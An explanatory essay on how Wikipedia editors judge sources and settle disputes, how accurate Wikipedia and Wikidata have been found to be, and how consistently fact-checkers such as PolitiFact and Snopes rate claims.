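All three policies depend on which publications count as reliable. Editors look for independence from the subject and a reputation for checking facts, and they may trust a source on one claim but not another. They argue about particular publications on a public page called the reliable sources noticeboard. To avoid repeating the same arguments, in 2018 they began a list of past decisions. *Perennial sources list*, an encyclopedia article about it, describes five categories:

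| Category | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Al Jazeera |
| Marginally reliable | They decide case by case | *National Review*, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for facts about a living person | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | They may cite it only in rare cases | *Daily Mail*, *The Sun*, Newsmax |
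| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it | Natural News, OpIndia |

A source's rating can depend on an article's date or subject. Editors consider the technology site CNET generally reliable up to October 2020. They have not agreed on a rating for the next two years, after a new owner took over. They rate it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing AI-generated articles full of mistakes. In 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, they rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They still consider it generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the US.

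The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was the first source editors deprecated. In February 2017, after a formal discussion, they decided that it had a "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Opponents said the paper was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. An editorial in *The Times* suggested that editors were less concerned about accuracy than about the *Mail*'s opinions. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, supported the decision, and editors upheld it after a challenge in 2019.

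According to Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources, editors may assume that a claim is wrong if it appears only in the *Mail*. If new or unregistered users add a link to the paper, a bot removes it. More experienced editors see a warning, which they can dismiss. Editors can still cite the *Mail* for its own views, and they are not supposed to remove old citations without looking at each one. Baigutanova and colleagues, whom *Perennial sources list* cites, found that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source.

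American conservatives say the list is biased against them. Editors have deprecated both left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats and right-wing ones such as Newsmax, but that doesn't show that they apply the same standard to both sides. A fair test would have judges count the errors in a sample of articles without knowing who published them. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues that ratings like these helped editors take a firm line against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and that editors more sympathetic to such ideas became discontented and left.

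### Text written by AI

Wikipedia's editors restrict how they may use AI to write articles and which AI-written publications they may cite. In August 2025, they allowed administrators to delete a page without the usual discussion if it contained clear signs that someone had pasted in a chatbot's output without reading it, such as a reply addressed to the user or references that do not exist.

In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors adopted a much broader guideline that bans using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language edition if they know both languages well enough to catch mistakes.

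The ban makes most sense as a way to protect verifiability. A language model can write a fluent sentence and cite a real source that does not support it, and another editor will discover this only by reading the source.

### How editors settle a dispute

Suppose an inquiry found that corroded cables caused a bridge to collapse. Ana states this as fact in a Wikipedia article, but Ben thinks she should attribute it to the inquiry because a professor doubts it. Ben can change the sentence himself. If Ana changes it back, they should stop editing the sentence and discuss it on the article's talk page, which anyone can read.

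If they can't agree, they can ask a volunteer who has not taken part for a non-binding third opinion. This is meant for disputes between two people. They can also post on a noticeboard to attract editors who know the relevant policy. For instance, they might ask on the reliable sources noticeboard whether the professor's personal website counts as a source.

A more formal step is a request for comment. Ben asks a neutrally worded question, such as "Should the article state the cause in Wikipedia's voice?", and editors from across the site usually have 30 days to answer. An editor who has not taken part then closes the discussion and announces the result. The closer should judge the arguments by Wikipedia policy, not just count votes. If twelve editors write "the inquiry was a whitewash" without a source and eight cite engineering journals, the closer can decide for the eight. If neither side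 has made the better case, the closer can declare no consensus, and the old wording usually stays. Editors can ask for a review if they think the closer misread the discussion.

The last step is the Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers whom editors elect. According to Wikipedia's arbitration requests page, the committee takes a case if a majority of arbitrators accept it, or if votes to accept outnumber the others by four. It rules on conduct, such as harassment or secret coordination, and can ban editors from a subject or the whole site. It would not decide what caused the bridge to collapse. Nobody on Wikipedia has the job of giving a final answer on content, so editors with enough time and patience can keep reopening a question.

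### Contentious topics

The committee allows extra restrictions on subjects that cause constant fights. To edit articles about the Arab–Israeli conflict, people need an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits. They are also limited in how often they can undo other people's changes. The World Jewish Congress has complained that the account requirement keeps out many Israelis who know the subject well.

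In January 2025, Wikipedia's arbitrators closed their fifth case since 2008 on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* reports that they banned eight editors from the subject, six of them broadly pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel. Bri (2025), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, describes a new penalty for editors who concentrate on the conflict. In any 30-day period, no more than a third of their edits to articles, drafts and talk pages can be about it.

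The arbitrators were judging conduct, but their decisions can still affect content because even a justified ban changes who can take part in the next discussion.

### The article titled "Gaza genocide"

An editor created this article on 29 December 2023, the day South Africa accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice. Its title was then "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". The following May, editors began a discussion about renaming it. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) gives the rough count:

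| Proposed title | Editors in favour |
|---|---|
| Gaza genocide question | 23 |
| Gaza genocide accusation | 26 |
| Gaza genocide | 32 |

Editors who supported the title "Gaza genocide" argued that reliable sources used this phrase most often and that many scholars agreed with it. They also said that a title names a subject without asserting that it exists, as with Wikipedia's article "Extraterrestrial life". Opponents cited the policy against judgmental titles. One pointed to the style guide, which recommends words such as "alleged" when wrongdoing is "asserted but undetermined". Another complained of a double standard, because the article accusing Hamas of genocide on 7 October 2023 still had "Allegations" in its title. An editor who had moderated the subject replied that the difference could be fair if scholars called one a genocide and not the other.

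Joe Roe, an archaeologist at the University of Bern, closed the discussion in July. After adjusting for editors who had supported both of the more cautious titles, he estimated that "Gaza genocide" led by about 31 to 27. He gave less weight to comments like "there is no Gaza genocide", which cited no policy. He found a "rough consensus" for "Gaza genocide".

That was a thin majority, and some of the evidence for a scholarly consensus was weak. In one poll that supporters cited, only a third of Middle East scholars called Israel's actions genocide, while 41% chose "major war crimes akin to genocide". But supporters did not need to prove the accusation true. Roe explained that they treated the title as mentioning the phrase, whereas opponents treated it as using the phrase to make a claim. The article's opening sentence still reported only that Israel "has been accused" of genocide.

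Editors later rewrote that opening, which made the distinction much harder to defend. According to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025), by November 2025 the article described the Gaza genocide in Wikipedia's own voice as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people".

On 2 November, Wales objected on the talk page, stressing that he was speaking only for himself. According to *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* (Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones, 2025), another editor had locked the article on 28 October and Wales was no longer an administrator, although some news outlets reported that he had locked it.

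Jimmy Wales argued that Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article broke the neutrality policy by stating a "highly contested" claim as fact. He quoted a line saying that editors cannot override the policy by consensus. Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias* gives part of his suggested opening, which would have reported that governments, campaign groups and legal bodies had either used or rejected the term "genocide". In a later interview, GZERO Media's *Wikipedia's cofounder says the site crossed a line on Gaza*, he said that taking a side would require near unanimity, and that news organisations such as Reuters and the BBC do not call it genocide in their own voice.

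One editor replied that the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion and many requests for comment. Another asked why Wikipedia should give "obviously partisan" governments and commentators the same weight as UN and human rights scholars, whom the editor considered largely impartial. The Signpost quotes Wales's answer: "Because that's what neutrality demands."

The neutrality policy gives some support to both sides. Under it, editors should weigh views by their support in reliable sources, and a government denying an accusation against itself or an ally is not an independent source on whether it is true. The policy also does not require near unanimity. But Wales's point about the news organisations is stronger, because editors rate Reuters and the BBC as reliable. If these outlets still attribute the claim, that is some evidence that it is contested, though they may also be cautious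 because a court case is open.

His appeal to a policy above consensus is harder to apply, because editors can decide what neutrality requires in a particular article only by discussing it and reaching a consensus.

In November 2026, the article's opening sentence still described the genocide as a fact. The introduction listed UN bodies, human rights groups and many scholars who had recognised it, and also reported Israel's denial and the disagreement of some academics and countries. The International Court of Justice had not ruled on South Africa's accusation. A ruling either way would give editors good reason to reopen the argument.

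### Published opinion or truth?

Wikipedia's sourcing policy used to define the threshold for including a claim as "verifiability, not truth". Critics of the phrase object that editors will repeat their sources' mistakes, and that an editor who knows better can't correct them. The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth* discusses the views of one such critic, John Siracusa.

The Italian Wikipedia's article on the "train of shame" shows how this can happen. The story concerns Italian refugees from Pula, now in Croatia, whose train passed through Bologna in February 1947. Lino Vivoda, for decades the only known witness, said that communists had threatened a strike if the train stopped there. Later writers added violent attacks on the refugees to the story. Vivoda rejected that version, but politicians including Giorgia Meloni, now Italy's prime minister, repeated it.

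In October 2025, the fact-checking group Nicoletta Bourbaki published the results of a search through archives and newspapers. As Bri and colleagues recount, the group found no record of a protest in the local police and government archives. One newspaper had reported at the time that about 2,200 refugees did stop at the station, where they received food and help. The Wikipedia article had been online since 2007. Editors rejected a proposal to delete the article, but they removed three photographs of other subjects, including a Holocaust train, and began rewriting the text.

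An editor who had searched the same archives in 2007 could not have used the findings, because that would have been original research. But the rules were only partly to blame, since existing policies already allowed editors to remove the article's out-of-context quotations and falsely labelled photographs.

Defenders of the rules usually argue that an open group of strangers cannot judge truth directly. Editors cannot easily check whether one of them is a historian or another witnessed an event, but they can check whether a book contains a sentence. An editor who had moderated disputes about Israel and the Palestinians told Jewish Journal that people who think Wikipedia is wrong should try to change the sources it uses.

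This is a good reason not to let editors settle every question from their own knowledge, but they still have to make some judgments about what is true. To deprecate the *Daily Mail* for fabrication, they had to decide that some of its stories were false. They also have to decide which scholars represent the consensus, and another editor told Jewish Journal that whichever side has more people looking will probably find more sources. Judging a publication's record is still easier than judging every claim in it, and other people can check the evidence.

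*Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by Wikipedia contributors, argues that articles must fit the known facts as well as have sources. It is advice, not policy, and editors can use it to leave out a sourced claim but not to add an unsourced one. Someone who can show that a newspaper got a date wrong may persuade other editors to leave the date out, but they cannot add the correct date until somebody publishes it.

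## How accurate and how stable Wikipedia and Wikidata are

An editor can follow every sourcing rule and still copy a wrong date, so researchers have to measure Wikipedia's accuracy separately. The best-known measurement is almost 21 years old.

### The comparison with Britannica

In December 2005, the journal Nature compared science articles from Wikipedia and the Encyclopædia Britannica. Its news staff sent 50 pairs of articles to experts, who did not know which article came from which encyclopedia, and received 42 usable reviews.

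| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors, such as misunderstood concepts | 4 | 4 |
| Factual errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Average of these per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Britannica's editors demanded a retraction. In their rebuttal, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), they complained that one reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and then reported omissions. For another topic, Nature's staff had joined passages from two Britannica articles with a linking phrase of their own. They also had not checked the reviewers' corrections. One reviewer wanted the Italian town of Crotone spelled "Crotona", and Nature counted Britannica's correct spelling as an error.

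Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. Its editors replied that they had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and that reviewers' mistakes would have affected both equally because the reviewers did not know which was which. They added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

Blind reviewing is a good answer to the complaint about unchecked corrections but a weaker answer to the complaint about excerpts, because a reviewer who sees only an introduction will report omissions regardless of who wrote it. If Nature shortened Britannica's articles more often than Wikipedia's, it inflated Britannica's error count. But even if every objection was right, at least 62 of Britannica's 123 errors would remain.

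The error totals may also depend on the reviewers. *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, a blog post, reports that topics with many errors in one encyclopedia tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.57). This may be because some topics are harder to write about or because some reviewers are stricter. Either way, later researchers can't treat "four errors per article" as a fixed property of Wikipedia and compare it with their own counts.

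Wikipedia had fewer than four million articles across all its languages in 2005 and now has more than 66 million. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) reports that researchers who repeated the comparison with larger samples found that Wikipedia typically surpassed general encyclopedias like Britannica. Hill and Shaw wrote that in 2019, so these comparisons are at least seven years old.

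### Medicine, the best-studied field

Other researchers have applied Nature's design to single subjects, especially in medicine. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues, 2014) took 100 drugs at random from a medical school's course list and checked the German Wikipedia for the facts on which two standard textbooks agreed. Wikipedia was 99.7% accurate and contained 83.8% of those facts. Six lecturers considered only 84 of the 224 missing facts relevant to a basic course.

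This was a fairly easy test. The pharmacologists checked only facts that both textbooks contained, so they would have missed a false claim about a subject the textbooks left out.

A Wikipedia article can be accurate in everything it states and still be a bad guide for a doctor because it leaves out too much. McGill University's *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?* describes a 2023 study that rated nearly two-thirds of Wikipedia's articles on 100 chemotherapy drugs as poor. The articles lost marks for missing information, such as how to give the drug and who should not take it.

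Other medical studies have found similar gaps. In *Wikipedia in Vascular Surgery Medical Education*, Wikipedia's articles averaged 12.5 out of 23 for completeness, compared with 21.3 for a surgical textbook. The article on abdominal aortic aneurysm scored 21.5, and the one on critical limb ischaemia, a severe blockage of the leg arteries, scored 1. In Hill and Shaw's summary of the research as a whole, what Wikipedia covers is good, but it covers many topics superficially.

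The most alarming result comes from a 2014 study that found incorrect information in nine of ten Wikipedia articles on the costliest medical conditions in the US, as Scientific American reported. However, a published letter, *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature*, points out that the reviewers chose for themselves which journal articles to treat as correct. Medical papers often disagree, so a reviewer could find an "error" in almost any article by choosing a paper that contradicted it. By contrast, Live Science's *How Accurate Is Wikipedia?* describes a study of ten types of cancer that found Wikipedia as accurate as the US National Cancer Institute's professionally edited database.

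### Two newer ways to find errors

Since experts are expensive, researchers have begun to look for errors with language models. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT every day for a month to find at least one error in the featured article on Wikipedia's main page. About 0.1% of articles have featured status, which requires a review for accuracy. Bayer, an experienced editor, checked all 56 alleged errors and confirmed 38. The confirmed errors were spread across 28 of the 31 articles.

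That 90% is less serious than it sounds because featured articles tend to be long. If an article makes 200 statements and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. However, Bayer considered a few of the confirmed errors nitpicky but the vast majority serious and important to correct. The error count is probably too low, since ChatGPT needed to find only one error per article and could have missed others.

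Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became the first Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere on the site dates the title to 1492.

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and had an AI system search the rest of Wikipedia for anything that contradicted them. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate may be higher because the system could have missed some contradictions.

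The overall rate of 3.3% measures how often statements conflict, not how often they are wrong. The sampled statement in a conflicting pair may be correct, and a false statement that no other article contradicts is not counted. Semnani and colleagues also give rates by subject, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. These are hard to reconcile with the overall rate, which is lower than all of them, so they are weak evidence about which subjects are worst. In a separate collection of 331 contradictions, just over half involved numbers, and 23% of the 331 involved numbers that differed by one, often years.

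### Does the source support the claim?

Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether its source supports it. The article on the actor Chris Pratt said that *People* magazine had ranked him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. The cited news story said the same, but Bayer concluded that the magazine had probably never numbered its list. Another article said that a Croatian peninsula had no roads until 1946, but its source said there were no roads *for vehicles* and mentioned older ones for pack animals.

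In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) measured how well claims were supported in 1,485 biographies. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to split each sentence into its smallest separate claims. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" would become three claims, and a cited page about her prizes might support only two of them.

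For each claim, the model then chose up to three sentences as the strongest evidence and scored the support from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It checked claims in an article's introduction against the rest of the article, because introductions often have no citations, and checked claims in the body against their cited sources.

Walden and colleagues counted claims that scored zero or less as unsupported. By that standard, the body of the article did not support 19.3% of the claims in introductions, and the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body. Most claims in introductions (82%) could not be traced to a source because the sentences that supported them had no citation.

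A missing link is often harmless. Many of the unsupported claims in introductions were dates and places of birth that appeared nowhere else in the article. Walden and colleagues checked only sources that anyone can read online, so they would have missed support in printed books or behind paywalls. Editors also sometimes put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, which makes it hard to match claims with sources.

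The scoring was uncertain because people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. When three of the researchers scored 160 claims by hand, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding the model's scores raised it to 0.65, so the model was about as consistent with the researchers as they were with one another. The 26.5% is best understood as a sign that the problem is common, at least in biographies.

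### Citations over time

Wikipedia's editors became better at providing citations between 2010 and 2020. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, used software to identify sentences that need a citation. The share of those sentences without one fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade, and by 2020 more than 60% had one. Sources that editors had deprecated or blacklisted never made up more than 1% of citations, though editors have listed only a small fraction of unreliable sources. The software checked whether a citation was present, but not whether it supported the sentence.

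*Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 English Wikipedia articles had at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025. News outlets supply nearly a third of all citations, and *Bringing Science to the Public* (Yang, 2026) found a moderate preference for liberal outlets. Differences in factual reliability largely did not explain this preference.

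A Wikipedia citation can also become unreliable when a journal retracts the cited paper. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes a study of 1,181 citations to retracted papers. Just over half of the citations predated the retraction, and the median time to correct one of these was 3.68 years. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences and about five years in the health sciences.

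One researcher told Retraction Watch that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the scientific papers Wikipedia cites. Haohan Shi, who led the study, replied that retractions are rare everywhere, so the low share does not show that editors are good at avoiding bad science. How long editors take to respond to a retraction is better evidence of how well they keep up. As with Cochrane reviews that nobody updates, a sentence about a retracted trial can stay out of date for years. This happens when none of the sentence's editors knows about the retraction.

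### What the revision history shows

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so anyone can see when an error appeared and how long it lasted. A 2003 IBM study, mentioned in doc.surf's *Reliability of Wikipedia*, found that editors usually repaired vandalism very quickly. Obvious vandalism is much easier to recognise than a plausible falsehood, and editors now have bots to help them.

Alexander Halavais, a professor, planted some subtle errors in Wikipedia, including a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Editors removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). But if Halavais planted them from one account, an editor who noticed one could have found the rest by checking that account's other edits.

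The philosopher P.D. Magnus ran a similar experiment in late 2007, with less reassuring results. Magnus published the raw data as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*. The false claims that nobody fixed include that Bertrand Russell wrote a volume of poetry and that René Descartes was a Freemason for a time. Magnus later repeated the experiment and reported "surprisingly similar results" in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023).

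Errors that survive the first few days can last for years. Two students made up a Scottish inventor of the electric toaster, and McGill University reports that the hoax lasted nearly a decade and that the BBC repeated it as fact. In Bayer's sample, an apparent vandal had changed the number of floors in a New York skyscraper in 2020, and the false number was still there five years later when the article appeared on the main page. A misleading statement that the actress Angela Lansbury had taken ownership of *Murder, She Wrote* had lasted since 2008.

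### Busy pages and quiet ones

Editors' attention is very uneven. In the German drug study, the most heavily edited article had 2,066 edits, about 8% of the sample's total, and the least edited had one. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the seven largest language editions studied, climate change articles averaged 269 revisions and biology articles 43. In the smallest editions, climate change articles averaged 29. Reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, are also concentrated on disputed subjects, which is why the Arbitration Committee limits them on articles about the Arab–Israeli conflict.

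Wikipedia articles generally improve when they get more attention. Baigutanova and colleagues found that the most-read pages began to lose their unreliable sources in 2016, two years before a random sample of pages did, and that the gap then widened. Wikipedia's coverage of Ebola included 56.2% of the topics on one checklist before the West African epidemic of 2013–2016 and 77.6% after it, according to *Contrasting academic and lay press print coverage*. Disagreement among editors may also help. Hill and Shaw cite a study in which articles on contentious topics tended to improve when their editors were more politically polarised.

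The number of people who have checked a sentence therefore matters more than its age. Suppose 10% of new sentences are wrong, and each well-informed reader has a 5% chance of noticing and fixing any error. After five readers, 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the errors remain, and about 8% of the surviving sentences are wrong. After 100 readers, only 0.6% of the errors remain, and fewer than one surviving sentence in a thousand is wrong.

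This example makes busy pages look more reliable than they are, because real errors are not all equally easy to spot. Thousands of people can read the wrong number of floors without any reason to doubt it. It also matters how easily readers can check the source. Yang found that editors were more likely to dispute claims based on open-access papers than claims based on paywalled ones. A sentence with a paywalled source may last longer simply because fewer people can read the source.

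Survival is more informative about publications, because each one appears in many articles. D'Ignazi and colleagues trained a model to predict from edit history alone whether editors had rated a source reliable. For English articles on climate change, it correctly identified 83% of the unreliable sources. How long a source stayed in articles was one of the best predictors. This is partly circular, because the editors who rate a source as unreliable also remove it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that editors act on their ratings than that the ratings are right.

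Change can also mean that an article is improving, so a stable article is not necessarily a better one. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) describes a study of how articles on fringe subjects, such as homeopathy, changed between 2001 and 2020. All nine articles that the study summarises moved towards the scientific critics' view.

### How Wikidata stores a fact

Each Wikidata statement belongs to an item, such as a person or a town, and has a property, such as "date of birth", and a value. Editors can add qualifiers, which give details or limits, and references, which say where the value came from. Every statement also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated.

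Unlike a Wikipedia sentence, an item can hold several answers to the same question. Suppose two sources disagree about when an invented composer, Anna Vell, was born:

| Item | Property | Value | Qualifier | Reference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Vell | Date of birth | 3 May 1712 | None | Parish register | Preferred |
| Anna Vell | Date of birth | 1710 | Circa | Biographical dictionary | Normal |

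Editors marked the first date as preferred because they think the register is better evidence, but kept the second because a serious source gives it. If they found that the dictionary's date was a misprint, they could deprecate it instead of deleting it, so that the next person who saw it in the dictionary would know it was wrong.

Researchers can count how many Wikidata statements have references, but the count is little evidence of accuracy. Editors have used bots to copy many facts from Wikipedia into Wikidata, and some references name only the language edition a fact came from, which adds no independent evidence. Even when a reference cites an outside publication, that publication may not support the statement. Walden and colleagues asked the same question about Wikipedia's sources.

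Wikidata's software also checks statements against constraints, which are rules that editors write for each property. It might flag a person who died before being born, or one with two equally ranked dates of birth. Editors can save the statement despite the warning. A constraint can catch an impossible value but not a plausible wrong one. If both of Vell's dates had normal rank, an editor could clear the warning and reduce the number of violations by deleting either date, including the correct one.

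Wikidata's simplified export omits much of this detail. For each property, it includes only the statements with the best available rank, and it leaves out qualifiers and references. A program would receive "3 May 1712" for Vell, with no sign that another source gives a different date or that this one comes from a parish register. If both dates had normal rank, the program would receive both, with nothing to help it choose between them.

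Editors may give one value a preferred rank without thinking the others are wrong. For a town's population, they often prefer the latest census figure, although the older figures were correct in their time. The simplified export keeps the latest figure but drops the qualifier that gives its year, so the program cannot tell when the figure was correct.

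## How fact-checkers choose and rate claims, and how far they agree

A fact-checker normally has to settle on one verdict, whereas a Wikidata item can list two conflicting dates of birth. PolitiFact, which a Florida newspaper started in 2007, publishes its procedure in detail, and researchers have compared its verdicts with those of several other fact-checkers.

### From statement to verdict

PolitiFact's reporters look for statements in speeches, news stories, campaign material and social media, and readers send in suggestions. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* lists five questions reporters ask before choosing a statement to check. Does the statement rest on a verifiable fact? Does it seem misleading or sound wrong? Is it significant? Are other people likely to repeat it? Would a typical person wonder whether it is true? Reporters don't check opinions, and they avoid obvious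 slips of the tongue.

Suppose a governor says, "I have cut unemployment in half." A PolitiFact reporter asks the governor's office for evidence, because PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker. The office sends a chart, but she can't rely on it, so she looks up the official statistics, which show that unemployment fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. She also reads what other fact-checkers have written and interviews two economists on the record, who point out that unemployment fell just as fast in the neighbouring states.

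The reporter suggests a rating of "half true". An assigning editor goes through the article with her until they agree on a rating, then takes it to two more editors. They discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether people could read it another way, whether the governor proved it, and how PolitiFact has rated similar statements. The three editors then vote, and two votes decide. Since the assigning editor has already agreed to the rating, it needs only one more vote.

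PolitiFact publishes each article with a list of sources, so readers can check the reasoning. Readers can also email the newsroom about mistakes. PolitiFact puts a notice at the top of the page for a major error and at the bottom for a minor one that leaves the rating unchanged, according to Wagner (2019), an outside assessor's report on PolitiFact. Wagner also found that PolitiFact did not tell readers how many correction requests it received or what came of them. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how often a challenged verdict changes.

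### Two rating scales

PolitiFact's scale has six ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but leaves out important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly false | Contains an element of truth, but ignores critical facts |
| False | Not accurate |
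| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and makes a ridiculous claim |

The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column rated misleading statements from one to four Pinocchios. One Pinocchio meant omissions or exaggerations without outright falsehood, and four meant a "whopper" (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*).

The two scales match only roughly. Claims given PolitiFact's bottom two ratings are equally false and differ only in how ridiculous they are. Wagner thought the line between "half true" and "mostly false" was unclear, and predicted that outside fact-checkers would agree with PolitiFact least often on those ratings. The governor, for example, gives a nearly correct figure but says "I have cut", taking credit for a fall that happened everywhere. An editor could reasonably call the wider fall either a missing detail or a critical fact.

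PolitiFact also has no rating for "unproven", so its editors must choose one of its six ratings even when neither the speaker nor anyone else has any evidence.

Some fact-checkers question using ratings at all. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that now owns PolitiFact, warned that readers can end up noticing only the rating, and that editors' standards may drift over the years.

### The code of principles

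Poynter also runs the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), whose code dates from 2016. To sign it, an organisation must be legally registered, and the team that applies must exist only to check facts. The applicant must have published at least one fact-check a week for six months, or for a year in countries that already have five or more signatories. At least 75% of its fact-checks must concern matters that could affect people's welfare. No government, party or politician may control what it publishes, and it must not focus unduly on one side.

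An assessor reviews each application first. IFCN describes assessors as journalism or media experts who know fact-checking in the country concerned. An advisory board helps oversee the process. The average review takes about six months, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*, and signatories that have renewed five times now go through it every two years.

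Some of these tests are easy to pass. In 2020, PolitiFact submitted ten of its own fact-checks, five on Democrats and five on Republicans, to show that it applied equal standards to both parties. Bigot (2020), that year's assessment, reports no example of unfair treatment, but even a biased organisation could probably find ten fair articles to submit. Wagner had used a better method the year before, looking at three months of fact-checks chosen at random, and found no systematic bias in the speakers or subjects. Wagner also noted that Poynter owns PolitiFact and runs the network that certifies it. Outside assessors reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

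Under its *Complaints Policy*, IFCN considers only whether a signatory has broken the code and does not hear appeals against verdicts. For a minor breach, it talks to the signatory. For a more serious one, it publishes a statement of the problem and the agreed remedy. It can suspend a signatory while it investigates or the signatory fixes the problem. It can also withdraw signatory status, and the organisation then has to wait at least two years to reapply.

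### How often fact-checkers agree

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker on statements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. According to the encyclopedia article *Fact checking*, PolitiFact had published 1,178 fact-checks and the *Post* 325, but only 77 statements were checked by both, of which 49 got the same rating and another 22 got close ratings. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, and much less on statements in the middle of the scale, as Wagner later predicted.

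Agreement on those 77 statements was 64% counting only exact matches and 92% counting close ratings too. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.52 in an earlier draft of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). According to the draft, this is much lower than social scientists accept when two people code the same data.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to look for matching claims among 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes, a site that began by investigating rumours, and 10,710 from PolitiFact. They found 749 matches. The ratings were the same for 521 and different for 228, so Lee and colleagues went through the 228 by hand to find out why:

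| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "scam" or "satire" | 98 |
| The two articles focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact was different | 57 |
| Snopes said "unproven" and PolitiFact said "false" | 13 |
| A real contradiction | 1 |

In the one contradiction, Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed about whether the politician Ben Carson meant illegal immigrants in particular when he wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship.

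The figure of one conflict in 749 pairs overstates how far the fact-checkers agree. In the 57 pairs with a different key fact, the software had matched claims that were not really the same. In one pair, the first claim was that five people died in the US Capitol riot and the second was that only one person died that day. Such pairs can't be used to measure agreement, and leaving them out raises the rate of exact agreement from 70% to 75%. But some of the 521 agreeing pairs may be mismatched too, since two different claims can easily both be false. The 59 differences in focus are also real differences to a reader. For example, both sites knew that members of Congress had not raised their own salaries by 21%, but Snopes rated the claim "false" while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because members' office budgets had gone up.

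The *Post*'s database lists 30,573 false or misleading statements that Donald Trump made during his first term. Markowitz and colleagues searched it for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse, and could not find 116 of them (22.6%). They describe this as disagreement about which statements to check. However, the data they received left out anything the *Post* had judged true or given only one Pinocchio, so some of the 116 may be statements that the *Post* checked and judged less harshly. That explanation fits the pattern of missing statements: 35% of those rated "half true" were missing, compared with about 20% at each lower rating.

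For the 109 statements that both the *Post* and PolitiFact rated, the correlation between their ratings was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. The *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won environmental awards, while PolitiFact called it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land.

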